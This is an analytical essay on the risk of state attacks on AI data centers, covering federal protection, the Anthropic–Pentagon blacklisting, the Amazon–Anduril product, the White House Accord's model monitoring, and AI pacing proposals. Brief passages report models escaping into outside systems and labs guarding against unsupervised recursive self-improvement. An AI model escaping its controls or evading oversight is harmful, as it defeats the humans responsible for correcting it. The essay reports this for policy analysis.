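The no-fly zones would be cheap. The FAA estimates they would cost $21 million to $31 million a year if more than 9,000 sites get them, or at most about $3,400 per site.

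Federal insurance would cost far more in a bad year. After September 11, 2001, Congress created a program that now pays 80 percent of insurers' terrorism losses above a deductible, up to a limit. The government charges no premium, though it can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on policyholders. The program excludes wars that Congress has declared, and it wouldn't cover a data center in the Gulf. Extending it to state attacks on AI facilities would leave taxpayers with most of the risk unless the government charged for the coverage.

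Companies could argue that the state should pay for protection because it is a public good, which economists define as something people benefit from whether or not they pay, and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Deterrence fits this definition well, because a credible threat to retaliate for attacks on American labs protects both OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither company could provide that deterrence alone. Threat intelligence fits fairly well, since an agency can send the same warning to every lab.

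Air defense for a particular campus isn't a public good, because an interceptor fired to save one data center can't also protect another, or a hospital. The state may have to operate the interceptors because companies aren't allowed to, but it could still charge the data center's owner.

Some public contribution can be fair if other people benefit. Suppose protecting a campus costs $300 million a year. The protection saves the owner an expected $200 million and everyone else, such as hospitals that use its cloud services, $150 million. The owner wouldn't buy it alone, although the total benefit of $350 million exceeds the cost. Both sides would gain if the state paid between $100 million and $150 million, but if it paid the full $300 million, the public would spend twice what it got back.

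Free protection can also subsidize building in dangerous places, as it may in the UAE. Suppose an exposed site would earn $200 million a year more than a safe one but need $300 million a year in extra defenses. The company would choose the safe site if it paid for those defenses, but the exposed one if the state paid, leaving company and state together $100 million a year worse off. People living nearby could also be put at risk. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) argue in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine the danger to civilians in wartime.

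This objection is much stronger for the Gulf than for the United States. Within the United States, developers choose sites mostly for power, land and permits, and the risk of a foreign missile probably differs little between Texas and Ohio. Free protection would therefore change few decisions about where in the country to build. It could still encourage racing, as in the earlier model of state cover, but only if rivals launched preventive attacks.

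The government can reduce both problems by requiring companies to protect themselves first. The FAA would consider whether an applicant for a no-fly zone had already taken reasonable steps, such as restricting access on the ground. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) says developers can reduce their exposure to foreign adversaries at every stage of a project. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that governments develop a security standard specifically for AI data centers, starting with current best practice.

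American rules require the owners of nuclear power plants to pay for guards and barriers that can hold off a specified level of armed attack, but not to defend against an enemy state. A similar rule for AI would make companies pay for protection against criminals, intruders and most hackers, while the government dealt with missiles and retaliation.

The companies' share looks affordable. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) estimates that cyber and physical defenses will need $2 billion in extra spending by 2030, compared with at least $500 billion for AI computing. Anthropic pays SpaceX $2 billion in less than two months. But $2 billion would buy only about two batteries of Patriot air defense missiles, so the estimate can't include much protection from the kind of attack that Iran carried out in the Gulf.

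## Anthropic, Amazon and the Pentagon

Companies that rely on the government for protection may have to give it something in return, such as military work on the government's terms. In 2026, Anthropic would not let the military use its model Claude for everything the law allows, and the Pentagon blacklisted it. That same year Amazon, whose Gulf data centers Iran had bombed, released a new product for the military. There is no good evidence that fear of attack drove either company's decision.

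### Why Anthropic refused

Anthropic already worked closely with the military. It had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, and its models were the first of their kind on classified military networks, as Toh and Mullins (2026) note in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*. The Intercept sued for records of the military's AI contracts, and *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the military also had close ties with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

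In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

After months of talks, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum in the last week of February 2026. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) covers the most drastic threat, which was to use the Defense Production Act. This 1950 law lets the president direct private companies' production for national defense. Anthropic still refused. President Trump then banned it from the whole federal government, and Hegseth designated it a "supply chain risk", a decision he announced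 in February and made formal in March.

The two threats are compatible, even though one treats Claude as indispensable and the other as too risky to use, because a product that an army depends on is a bigger risk if its maker can restrict it. This was the core of the Pentagon's case. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued that military policy can't be "in the hands of one private company". Hegseth argued that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations. Anthropic answered that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

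A military has good reason to want a tool that won't refuse an order in combat, and a company can normally decide what it sells. The Pentagon could have ended the dispute by buying from another company. The lawsuits are about whether it could also punish Anthropic for saying no.

The $200 million contract gave the government little leverage, because by the summer of 2026 Anthropic was taking in that much in little more than a day. Hegseth's order was far more dangerous. It barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, which rents its computing power from such contractors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft account for about $269 billion of its main computing commitments, and all three share the Pentagon's big cloud contract. If they had fully complied with the order, Anthropic could have lost much of its computing power without any military attack.

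### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | Federal court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | August 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Result | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |
| Main finding | The government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety | The Pentagon had reasonable grounds and did not retaliate |
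| Effect | Strikes down one designation and blocks both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work for it |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that Anthropic's products did not pose a meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). The appeals court majority in Washington took the Pentagon's worry about reliability more seriously. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

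The main law at issue in the Washington case was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Congress passed it in 2018, largely out of concern that foreign governments could spy on or sabotage American agencies through the products those agencies buy. Hegseth used it against an American lab that had openly told him what its product would not do. Officials can therefore also use powers meant to protect against foreign states to pressure a domestic company.

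On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many to base a forecast on, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

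Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. But it had a reason to emphasize the damage in court, and its revenue more than doubled the next quarter. Revenue might have grown even faster without the designation, but the dispute clearly didn't cripple the company.

### The labs that could replace it

By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. In late October, Toh and Mullins were less sure that the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, but the reports they cite of it struggling to remove Claude from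 critical systems date from March, before most of the transition.

The Pentagon also made new deals with other labs, including one in April with Google for classified work. Toh and Mullins think these deals give the military more control over how it uses the models than Anthropic would allow. They also say the military is relying more on OpenAI.

Competition between labs helped the government, because a lab that refuses a military use on its own loses the business to a rival and may not prevent the use. A lab that slows down or tightens its security alone faces the same problem. The government can exploit this problem without offering anyone protection.

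The Pentagon's leverage has limits. The military mostly rents AI, and Toh and Mullins point out that some parts of the military depend so heavily on one supplier that they can't easily switch. Taxpayers funded the development of the Maven Smart System, which American forces use to choose targets, but Palantir owns it. If Claude was as hard to replace as the March reports suggest, Anthropic could refuse partly because the Pentagon needed it too.

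### The letter about an Anthropic model

In June 2026 more than 30 people from industry and universities asked the administration to free one of Anthropic's models, citing international competition and the need to patch vulnerabilities in computer networks (Kelley, 2026, *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*).

These reasons suggest that the letter was about access to a model that helps defenders find and fix security flaws. It seems to have had little to do with autonomous weapons or surveillance, and the reasons don't include any danger to Anthropic itself. But the letter points to a stronger form of leverage than a military contract, because a lab can lose its lead if officials can hold back a finished model.

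### What Amazon arranged with Anduril

On June 30, 2026, AWS and the defense company Anduril presented a joint product at an AWS conference in Washington. It combines AWS Outposts, which lets customers run Amazon's cloud software on equipment at their own sites, with Anduril's Menace-I, a rugged mobile data center. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the companies designed it for military commanders and first responders in remote areas or places with poor or no network connections.

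AWS chose Anduril as "a preferred edge provider" for defense and national security customers (ExecutiveBiz, 2026). Edge computing means running software near the people who use it instead of in a distant data center. Anduril supplies portable hardware to Amazon's military customers, and the announced arrangement does not protect Amazon's own buildings. *Anduril and Amazon's mobile data center venture aims to bring edge computing* (Novelly, 2026) describes Anduril as AWS's preferred national security provider, which could be misread to mean that Amazon had hired Anduril to guard its data centers.

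The hardware also predates the strikes, since Anduril was promoting Menace-I in September 2025, about six months before Iran first hit AWS. ASDNews' *Menace-I Brings Petabyte-Scale Processing to the Warfighter* (2025) describes a more powerful version for AI work that would not need "fragile reach-back to distant data centers". The sales pitch was that troops could lose their connection, which would have been a reason to buy it even if no data center had ever been attacked.

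The companies don't seem to have disclosed when they began planning the joint product. Iran's strikes might have sped it up or helped to sell it. Tom Keane, a senior vice president at Anduril, told The Washington Times (2026) that Menace could replace some of the data center infrastructure lost to Iranian missiles or other attacks. He added that people had found that infrastructure too hard to rebuild in the field.

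Keane's remark is the closest link between the strikes and the deal, but he works for the company that sells the hardware, and he was describing what customers could do with it, not why Amazon wanted a partnership. A mobile unit is also far too small to replace a cloud data center. It could keep a command post working after an attack, but it couldn't restore service to the banks and delivery apps that relied on Amazon in the Gulf.

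The strikes may still have brought Amazon closer to the Pentagon by giving the military a reason to buy more from it. Amazon would then be profiting from the military's fear of attack, which is very different from making concessions to the government because Amazon itself fears attack.

### How contracts could lead to dependence

Becoming a target could draw a company closer and closer to its government. If an enemy attacks the company's data centers because of its military contracts, the company needs air defense, intelligence or a threat of retaliation, which only the government can provide. Officials can ask for more military work or fewer restrictions in return, and agreeing would make the company an even more attractive target.

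A Pentagon contract probably makes an American company a more likely target. Iran cited Amazon's military work, but it also threatened a bank and a carmaker for other reasons.

There is less evidence that an attack leads a company to seek government protection. AWS may have privately asked for air defense, but the public appeal it signed in August was about hackers.

Protection gives the government more leverage when the danger of attack is greater. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company earns $100 million a year from a military contract and owns a $10 billion data center. An enemy has a 0.5 percent chance of destroying the site each year, and government protection halves that chance. The protection is then worth $25 million a year. If the government threatens to end both the contract and the protection, and the enemy would still target the company, refusing the government's demands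 costs the company $125 million a year, four fifths of it in lost revenue. In a war zone where the chance of destruction was 5 percent, the protection would be worth $250 million a year, more than twice the value of the contract.

A government should therefore gain much more leverage from protecting a data center in the Gulf than one in Ohio. But the host country provides much of the air defense in the Gulf, so Abu Dhabi would have some of that leverage instead of Washington.

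The Anthropic dispute is a useful test because the government was openly trying to force a company to change its terms. It threatened to use emergency powers, then banned the company from federal work and pressured its business partners. There are no reports that it threatened to leave Anthropic unprotected. Such a threat would have been awkward to carry out, because Anthropic's models run in data centers owned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and the government has its own reasons to protect those. It could more easily stop warning Anthropic about foreign spies, but then a rival state might steal technology that the government wants to keep in American hands.

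Anthropic's worries about foreign states did not make it accept the Pentagon's terms either. It had asked the White House in March 2025 for classified channels to the intelligence agencies, so it knew that it might need the government's help. But Hegseth's ultimatum came a few days before Iran's first strikes, and a lab that had just lost computers in a strike might have been more willing to compromise.

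Losing military business doesn't remove the danger of a state attack on a company. An enemy would have one less reason to attack Anthropic during an ordinary war, but a state that feared Anthropic's lead in AI would have as much reason as before. Anthropic would also still share suppliers, and perhaps buildings, with the military.

Toh and Mullins argue, on grounds of democratic control, that the government should rebuild its own ability to develop and run military AI, especially the data systems that models draw on. This could also weaken the circle, because a military that ran its most sensitive work on its own computers would give enemies less reason to attack commercial data centers. Cloud providers have little reason to push for the change because they would lose revenue.

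### Other reasons to stay close

Revenue is the most obvious reason for a company to work with the government. On the day Amazon presented the Anduril product, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is in charge of America's nuclear weapons, announced a classified cloud set up with AWS. According to NNSA (2026), it is the first cloud with agency-wide authorization to process secret nuclear data. It will also host the agency's first work for the Genesis Mission, a government program to speed up science with AI. Such a customer is valuable to Amazon whether or not its data centers are bombed.

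Chip exports give companies another reason to stay on good terms with the administration. Nvidia needs the US government's permission to sell its best chips in many countries, and American labs need those chips to build data centers there. OpenAI's campus in Abu Dhabi depended on a 2025 deal between the United States and the UAE. A company that has fallen out with the administration could have trouble getting similar help.

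Companies also want to influence regulation, because officials can support or oppose new safety laws, speed up permits for power plants, and challenge state rules that block data centers. For a developer in a close race, any of these decisions could matter more from month to month than a small chance of a missile strike.

The timing fits these explanations better than fear of attack. The Pentagon brought technology companies into Project Maven, its main effort to use AI for targeting, in 2017. Google left the next year after thousands of employees protested, and Palantir took over its contract. Amazon and Microsoft also worked on the project. All of this happened years before Iran attacked a data center. Google returned to classified work in 2026, after the first strikes but also just after the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic and needed other suppliers.

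Neither Anthropic nor Amazon seems to have given fear of attack as its reason for moving closer to the Pentagon or further away. Their silence doesn't rule it out, since companies might not admit a fear that would worry customers and investors, but the known facts can be explained without it.

### What the White House Accord offers

Four days after Anthropic lost in the appeals court, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined President Trump to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. Leaders of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, also signed. Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six companies, although they own many of the data centers that labs depend on.

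*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of safety checks. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team is to check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor is also to assess the controls, and a committee of independent board members is to oversee all of this.

On December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

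| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is keeping to the accord |

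The promises are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. On the last item, the White House says only that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

None of the accord's published commitments requires the government to defend a data center, share intelligence or retaliate against an attacker. The accord also gives the government little oversight, since the companies hire their own auditors, who report to the companies' boards.

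It mainly responds to the danger that AI models themselves pose. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed tests in which their models got into outside systems, and the companies promised controls to prevent this. As a side benefit, such controls may make a lab's computers harder for a foreign spy to misuse.

If there is a bargain, it is that the companies police themselves and, for now, avoid stricter regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that Trump called the pact "morally binding" but that it leaves room for laws later. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting the companies to accept responsibility. A company could sign to avoid legislation from Congress even if the threat of drones played no part in its decision.

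The accord also shows that a company can cooperate with one part of the government while fighting another. Michael, who had argued the Pentagon's side against Anthropic, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the December dates with the company. Anthropic remained blacklisted after signing, and two weeks later it asked the court for a rehearing.

The task force could still offer protection. At its first official meeting in October, it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of AI risk, including cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the group has 120 days to answer difficult questions about AI policy, which gives it until about mid-February 2027.

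## Whether companies slow down to avoid attack

A lab that worries about a preventive attack could develop its models more slowly to look less threatening to the state that might launch one. It could instead keep up its pace and hope that state comes to believe nobody will use the finished AI against it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could encourage that belief.

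### A promise instead of a slowdown

Patell and Guest define restraint as a decision not to threaten another country's survival, even with AI that would make it easy. Restraint doesn't require anyone to train models more slowly, so a lab should prefer it to a slowdown. A promise of restraint that worked would lower the risk of attack and leave the lab's lead intact.

The promise is hard to make believable. In an invented example, dominating the world is worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one, and a rival state can't tell which it faces. If the government spends 30 on a gesture of goodwill, that money is gone whatever it does next. An aggressive government would therefore make the gesture to avoid an attack, then dominate the world anyway to gain the 100.

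A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but only if it is large enough. A penalty of 30 would still leave the aggressive government a gain of 70. In Patell and Guest's basic model, the promise holds only if V ≤ m, where V is the gain from dominance and m is the penalty. With a large enough penalty, the rival can rely on the promise even though it still doesn't know what kind of government it faces.

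Few penalties are that large. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country that dominated the world would need a good reputation abroad less. Governments also change, so a rival has to worry about the next president too.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure whether AI can bring dominance, whether the United States will achieve it first, or whether the United States would abuse its position. Modest reassurance might then prevent a war. They are probably right that this case is more realistic, but a state with so many doubts is less likely to attack even without reassurance.

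### What a lab could promise by itself

Most of these measures are for the government, although private companies build the most capable American models. Patell and Guest reply that any threat to another country would come from the government, which can buy the AI it needs. The government may also work more closely with the labs over time, and foreign governments may assume that it does even if it doesn't. Chinese military researchers, for example, linked Google DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo to the power of the American state.

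The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports this reply. Anthropic refused to allow certain military uses of Claude, and the Pentagon turned to Anthropic's competitors. One lab's refusal would do little to reassure a rival state if another lab took on the work.

Patell and Guest say very little about what their measures would cost a company, so the last column here is a rough judgment:

| Measure | Could a lab do it alone? | Likely commercial cost |
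|---|---|---|
| Public promises and talks with foreign officials | Yes, but only on its own behalf | Very low |
| Instructing models to respect other countries' sovereignty | Yes | Low, apart from some military sales |
| Chips that prevent models from having certain dangerous capabilities | No, it would need new hardware | High if the limits also block useful research |
| Cautious appointments, tighter oversight of secret weapons and a stronger role for Congress in decisions on war | No | Little or none |
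| Keeping chips abroad as a pledge of good behavior | Partly | The risk of losing the chips |
| Weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | No | Little, unless the lab helps to build them |
| Automatic shutdown of important military systems after an American first strike | No | Outages if the systems share a commercial data center and the trigger misfires |

Instructing models to respect sovereignty would be the easiest step for a lab. Developers already publish documents describing how their models should behave, and adding a line about sovereignty would make no difference to a bank or a software company using the model. But training doesn't always make a model follow these instructions, and anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove the model's restrictions, so a foreign government would have to trust that nobody had made an unrestricted copy.

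Verification would also have to rule out secret models elsewhere in the country. A lab can admit inspectors, but it can't prove that no other American company or agency has a hidden data center. Governments have solved similar problems. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. *The Closing Window* (2026) also cites the START nuclear treaties as a precedent, but warns that major powers may find intrusive inspections of AI politically unacceptable.

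Keeping chips abroad would be a stronger signal. The United States would place many of them in a country it had little control over, and American users would run them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. A lab could also move some chips abroad itself. It could still use them, so the pledge would waste less than most costly signals.

A lab with $10 billion of chips abroad would lose them if the US government broke its promise, which the lab couldn't control. If there was a 1 percent chance of that each year, the expected loss would be $100 million a year. The government would have to compensate the lab, and would then be the one making the pledge. OpenAI's site in Abu Dhabi is already within Iran's reach, but it doesn't serve as a pledge because Iran and the United States have no agreement about what would keep it safe.

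Limiting what a model can do could be the most expensive measure for a lab. A model that can help design medicines or materials might also help design weapons, so a limit strict enough to reassure a rival could remove much of what customers pay for. Patell and Guest say such broad limits could be "prohibitively costly".

A promise can also backfire. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons might lead other countries to think such weapons are on the way. A lab that suddenly promised not to help conquer anyone could raise the same suspicion.

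### Why an attack may never come

If a preventive attack is unlikely, a lab doesn't need to reassure anyone. Rendall and colleagues accept that states have gone to war for fear that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but give several reasons why AI might not cause such a war. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and leaders with no experience of it will probably dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's project. Bombing its data centers might, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and neither seems likely to go to war over an activity that looks harmless.

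The first of these doubts may not last. President Trump has already declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", though a leader can believe this because AI matters for trade and ordinary weapons, without believing in superintelligence. Nuclear weapons give more reason to doubt that a state would launch a missile strike than that it would attempt covert sabotage, which it may try even if it will probably fail.

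Rendall and colleagues also warn that a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. But China does not yet seem to be racing toward superintelligence, at least in public. A government that doesn't expect superintelligence to give a decisive advantage has less reason to attack whoever is closest to building it.

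Slowing down to avoid a small risk of attack is not worthwhile for a company. With the figures from the earlier example of a single lab, if slowing down cut the risk of attack from 2 percent to half a percent, the fast project would be worth about 97 and the slow one about 79. The lab would give up a fifth of the project's value to avoid a much smaller expected loss.

### Slower construction

The strikes of 2026 prompted a call to slow down, but only in building data centers. In October, Mehdi Paryavi, a UN adviser who founded a think tank called the International Data Center Authority, argued that Europe should build its AI data centers more slowly. He worries that a war could destroy a site that can cost $25 billion and take years to complete (Kitson, 2026, *UN adviser says AI data centres now major military targets*). Euronews' *Data centres are the new front line* (2026) presented the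 strikes in Ukraine as a reason for Europe to rethink where it builds.

Paryavi wants Europe to concentrate its data centers in a few heavily secured zones, perhaps underground or behind missile defenses. Emirati officials, by contrast, are leaning toward spreading out most of their planned campus, which takes more interceptors but puts less at risk in any one attack. Paryavi also thinks the zones would help with shortages of labor and energy, which are good reasons to plan construction carefully even in peacetime.

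He concedes that such protection may slow the expansion of AI. That would be a side effect, since he wants to avoid losing expensive buildings and is not asking anyone to hold back their models. The European Commission had recently invited bids for several AI "gigafactories" and had not said whether the danger of war would change its plans. Delaying those sites would probably do little to slow the leading American labs.

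A company can reduce the risk of a wartime strike by building in a safer location. If it builds more slowly, it has less to lose if war breaks out and more time to add defenses. Neither choice does much to reduce the risk of a preventive attack, because a rival that fears a lab's lead will fear it just as much if the lab trains its models in Norway. Only developing AI more slowly could address that fear.

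A company could slow AI development without buying fewer chips. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting how much computing power AI companies use to make their models more capable. The companies could use the rest for purposes such as safety research and some kinds of product development, so they would still have a reason to buy chips.

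A rival that saw the lab keep adding chips might not be reassured. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that if computing power keeps growing during a pause, a country that cheats can reach the frontier sooner. For example, if computing power doubled every year, a secret project that would take a year on today's machines would take only three months after a two-year pause.

Companies also have financial reasons to keep building and training. *Who Can Say No?* argues that investors have bet on speed, that nobody can undo what has already been built, and that the rest is priced on the same bet. Anthropic's long-term commitments to its computing suppliers fit this description.

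### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one.

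The stated reason for the waiting period is the danger from AI itself, not a threat from a foreign state. The period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better ones. When Amodei first called for a slower pace in September, he said two things had convinced him. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation, and OpenAI's models had escaped in July.

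Anthropic's chief science officer gives a similar reason. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argues that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight because they are still uncertain about alignment, meaning whether a model will reliably do what they intend. He was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that labs commit to common limits on their models and not cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

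Pachocki would base the limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which can make a model considerably more capable. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Labs could respond to a limit by doing more reinforcement learning, or use the time to find better training methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, would welcome such a limit but think other kinds would work better, partly because a lab could game this one.

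For the same reasons, a six-week delay in pretraining doesn't mean six weeks without progress. Anthropic was also moving quickly before the delay. METR estimated in November that the company's benchmark scores had improved in one year by as much as would previously have taken two (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). At that rate, a lab that lost six full weeks would still make about 21 months' worth of progress, at the old pace, in the rest of the year. Anthropic commissioned the estimate and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't fully check it.

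Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading on news of the delay. They had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before. One morning of trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that a lab can announce a short delay without frightening its shareholders.

Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all companies, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic currently observes on its own. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop. It identifies an obstacle to slowing down alone, which is that each firm may expect its rival to press ahead. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has joined Altman and Musk in backing the idea of pacing, and more than 1,300 computer scientists have asked the US government to support the tools it would need. It is easy for a company to voice support,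 though, and *The Closing Window* predicts that AI companies will lobby against restraint.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms would find it easier to slow down if they bore more of the harm that racing does to others. An uninsured risk of attack could have a similar effect if companies believed that slowing down would reduce that risk.

Anthropic's waiting period might lower the risk of attack, although the company introduced it for another reason. Fully automated AI research is the clearest red line in the MAIM thesis, and the wait should delay it a little. For the delay to lower the risk, a rival state would have to know about it and believe it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* could help, because it reports how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its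 computing power. Outside evaluators whom Anthropic has agreed to admit are to monitor these figures. China might not trust evaluators chosen by an American lab, but it would have more information than it does now.

The same openness could alarm a rival, since Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if an intelligence explosion were visible. Larsen and colleagues already see "remarkable acceleration" over the past year in the graph Pachocki published. If the acceleration continues, labs that publish such figures to justify a slower pace may also convince foreign governments that the danger is real.

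Amodei's plan would not remove the main reason for a preventive attack either. He wants to give labs time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead, but a rival would fear that lead. Reducing that lead would take an agreement with China, the last of his three steps. *Agreements Have a Clock* explains why Washington would hesitate to slow down without an agreement. If the leader advances more slowly than the follower can through its own research, the follower overtakes it unless the leader finishes first.
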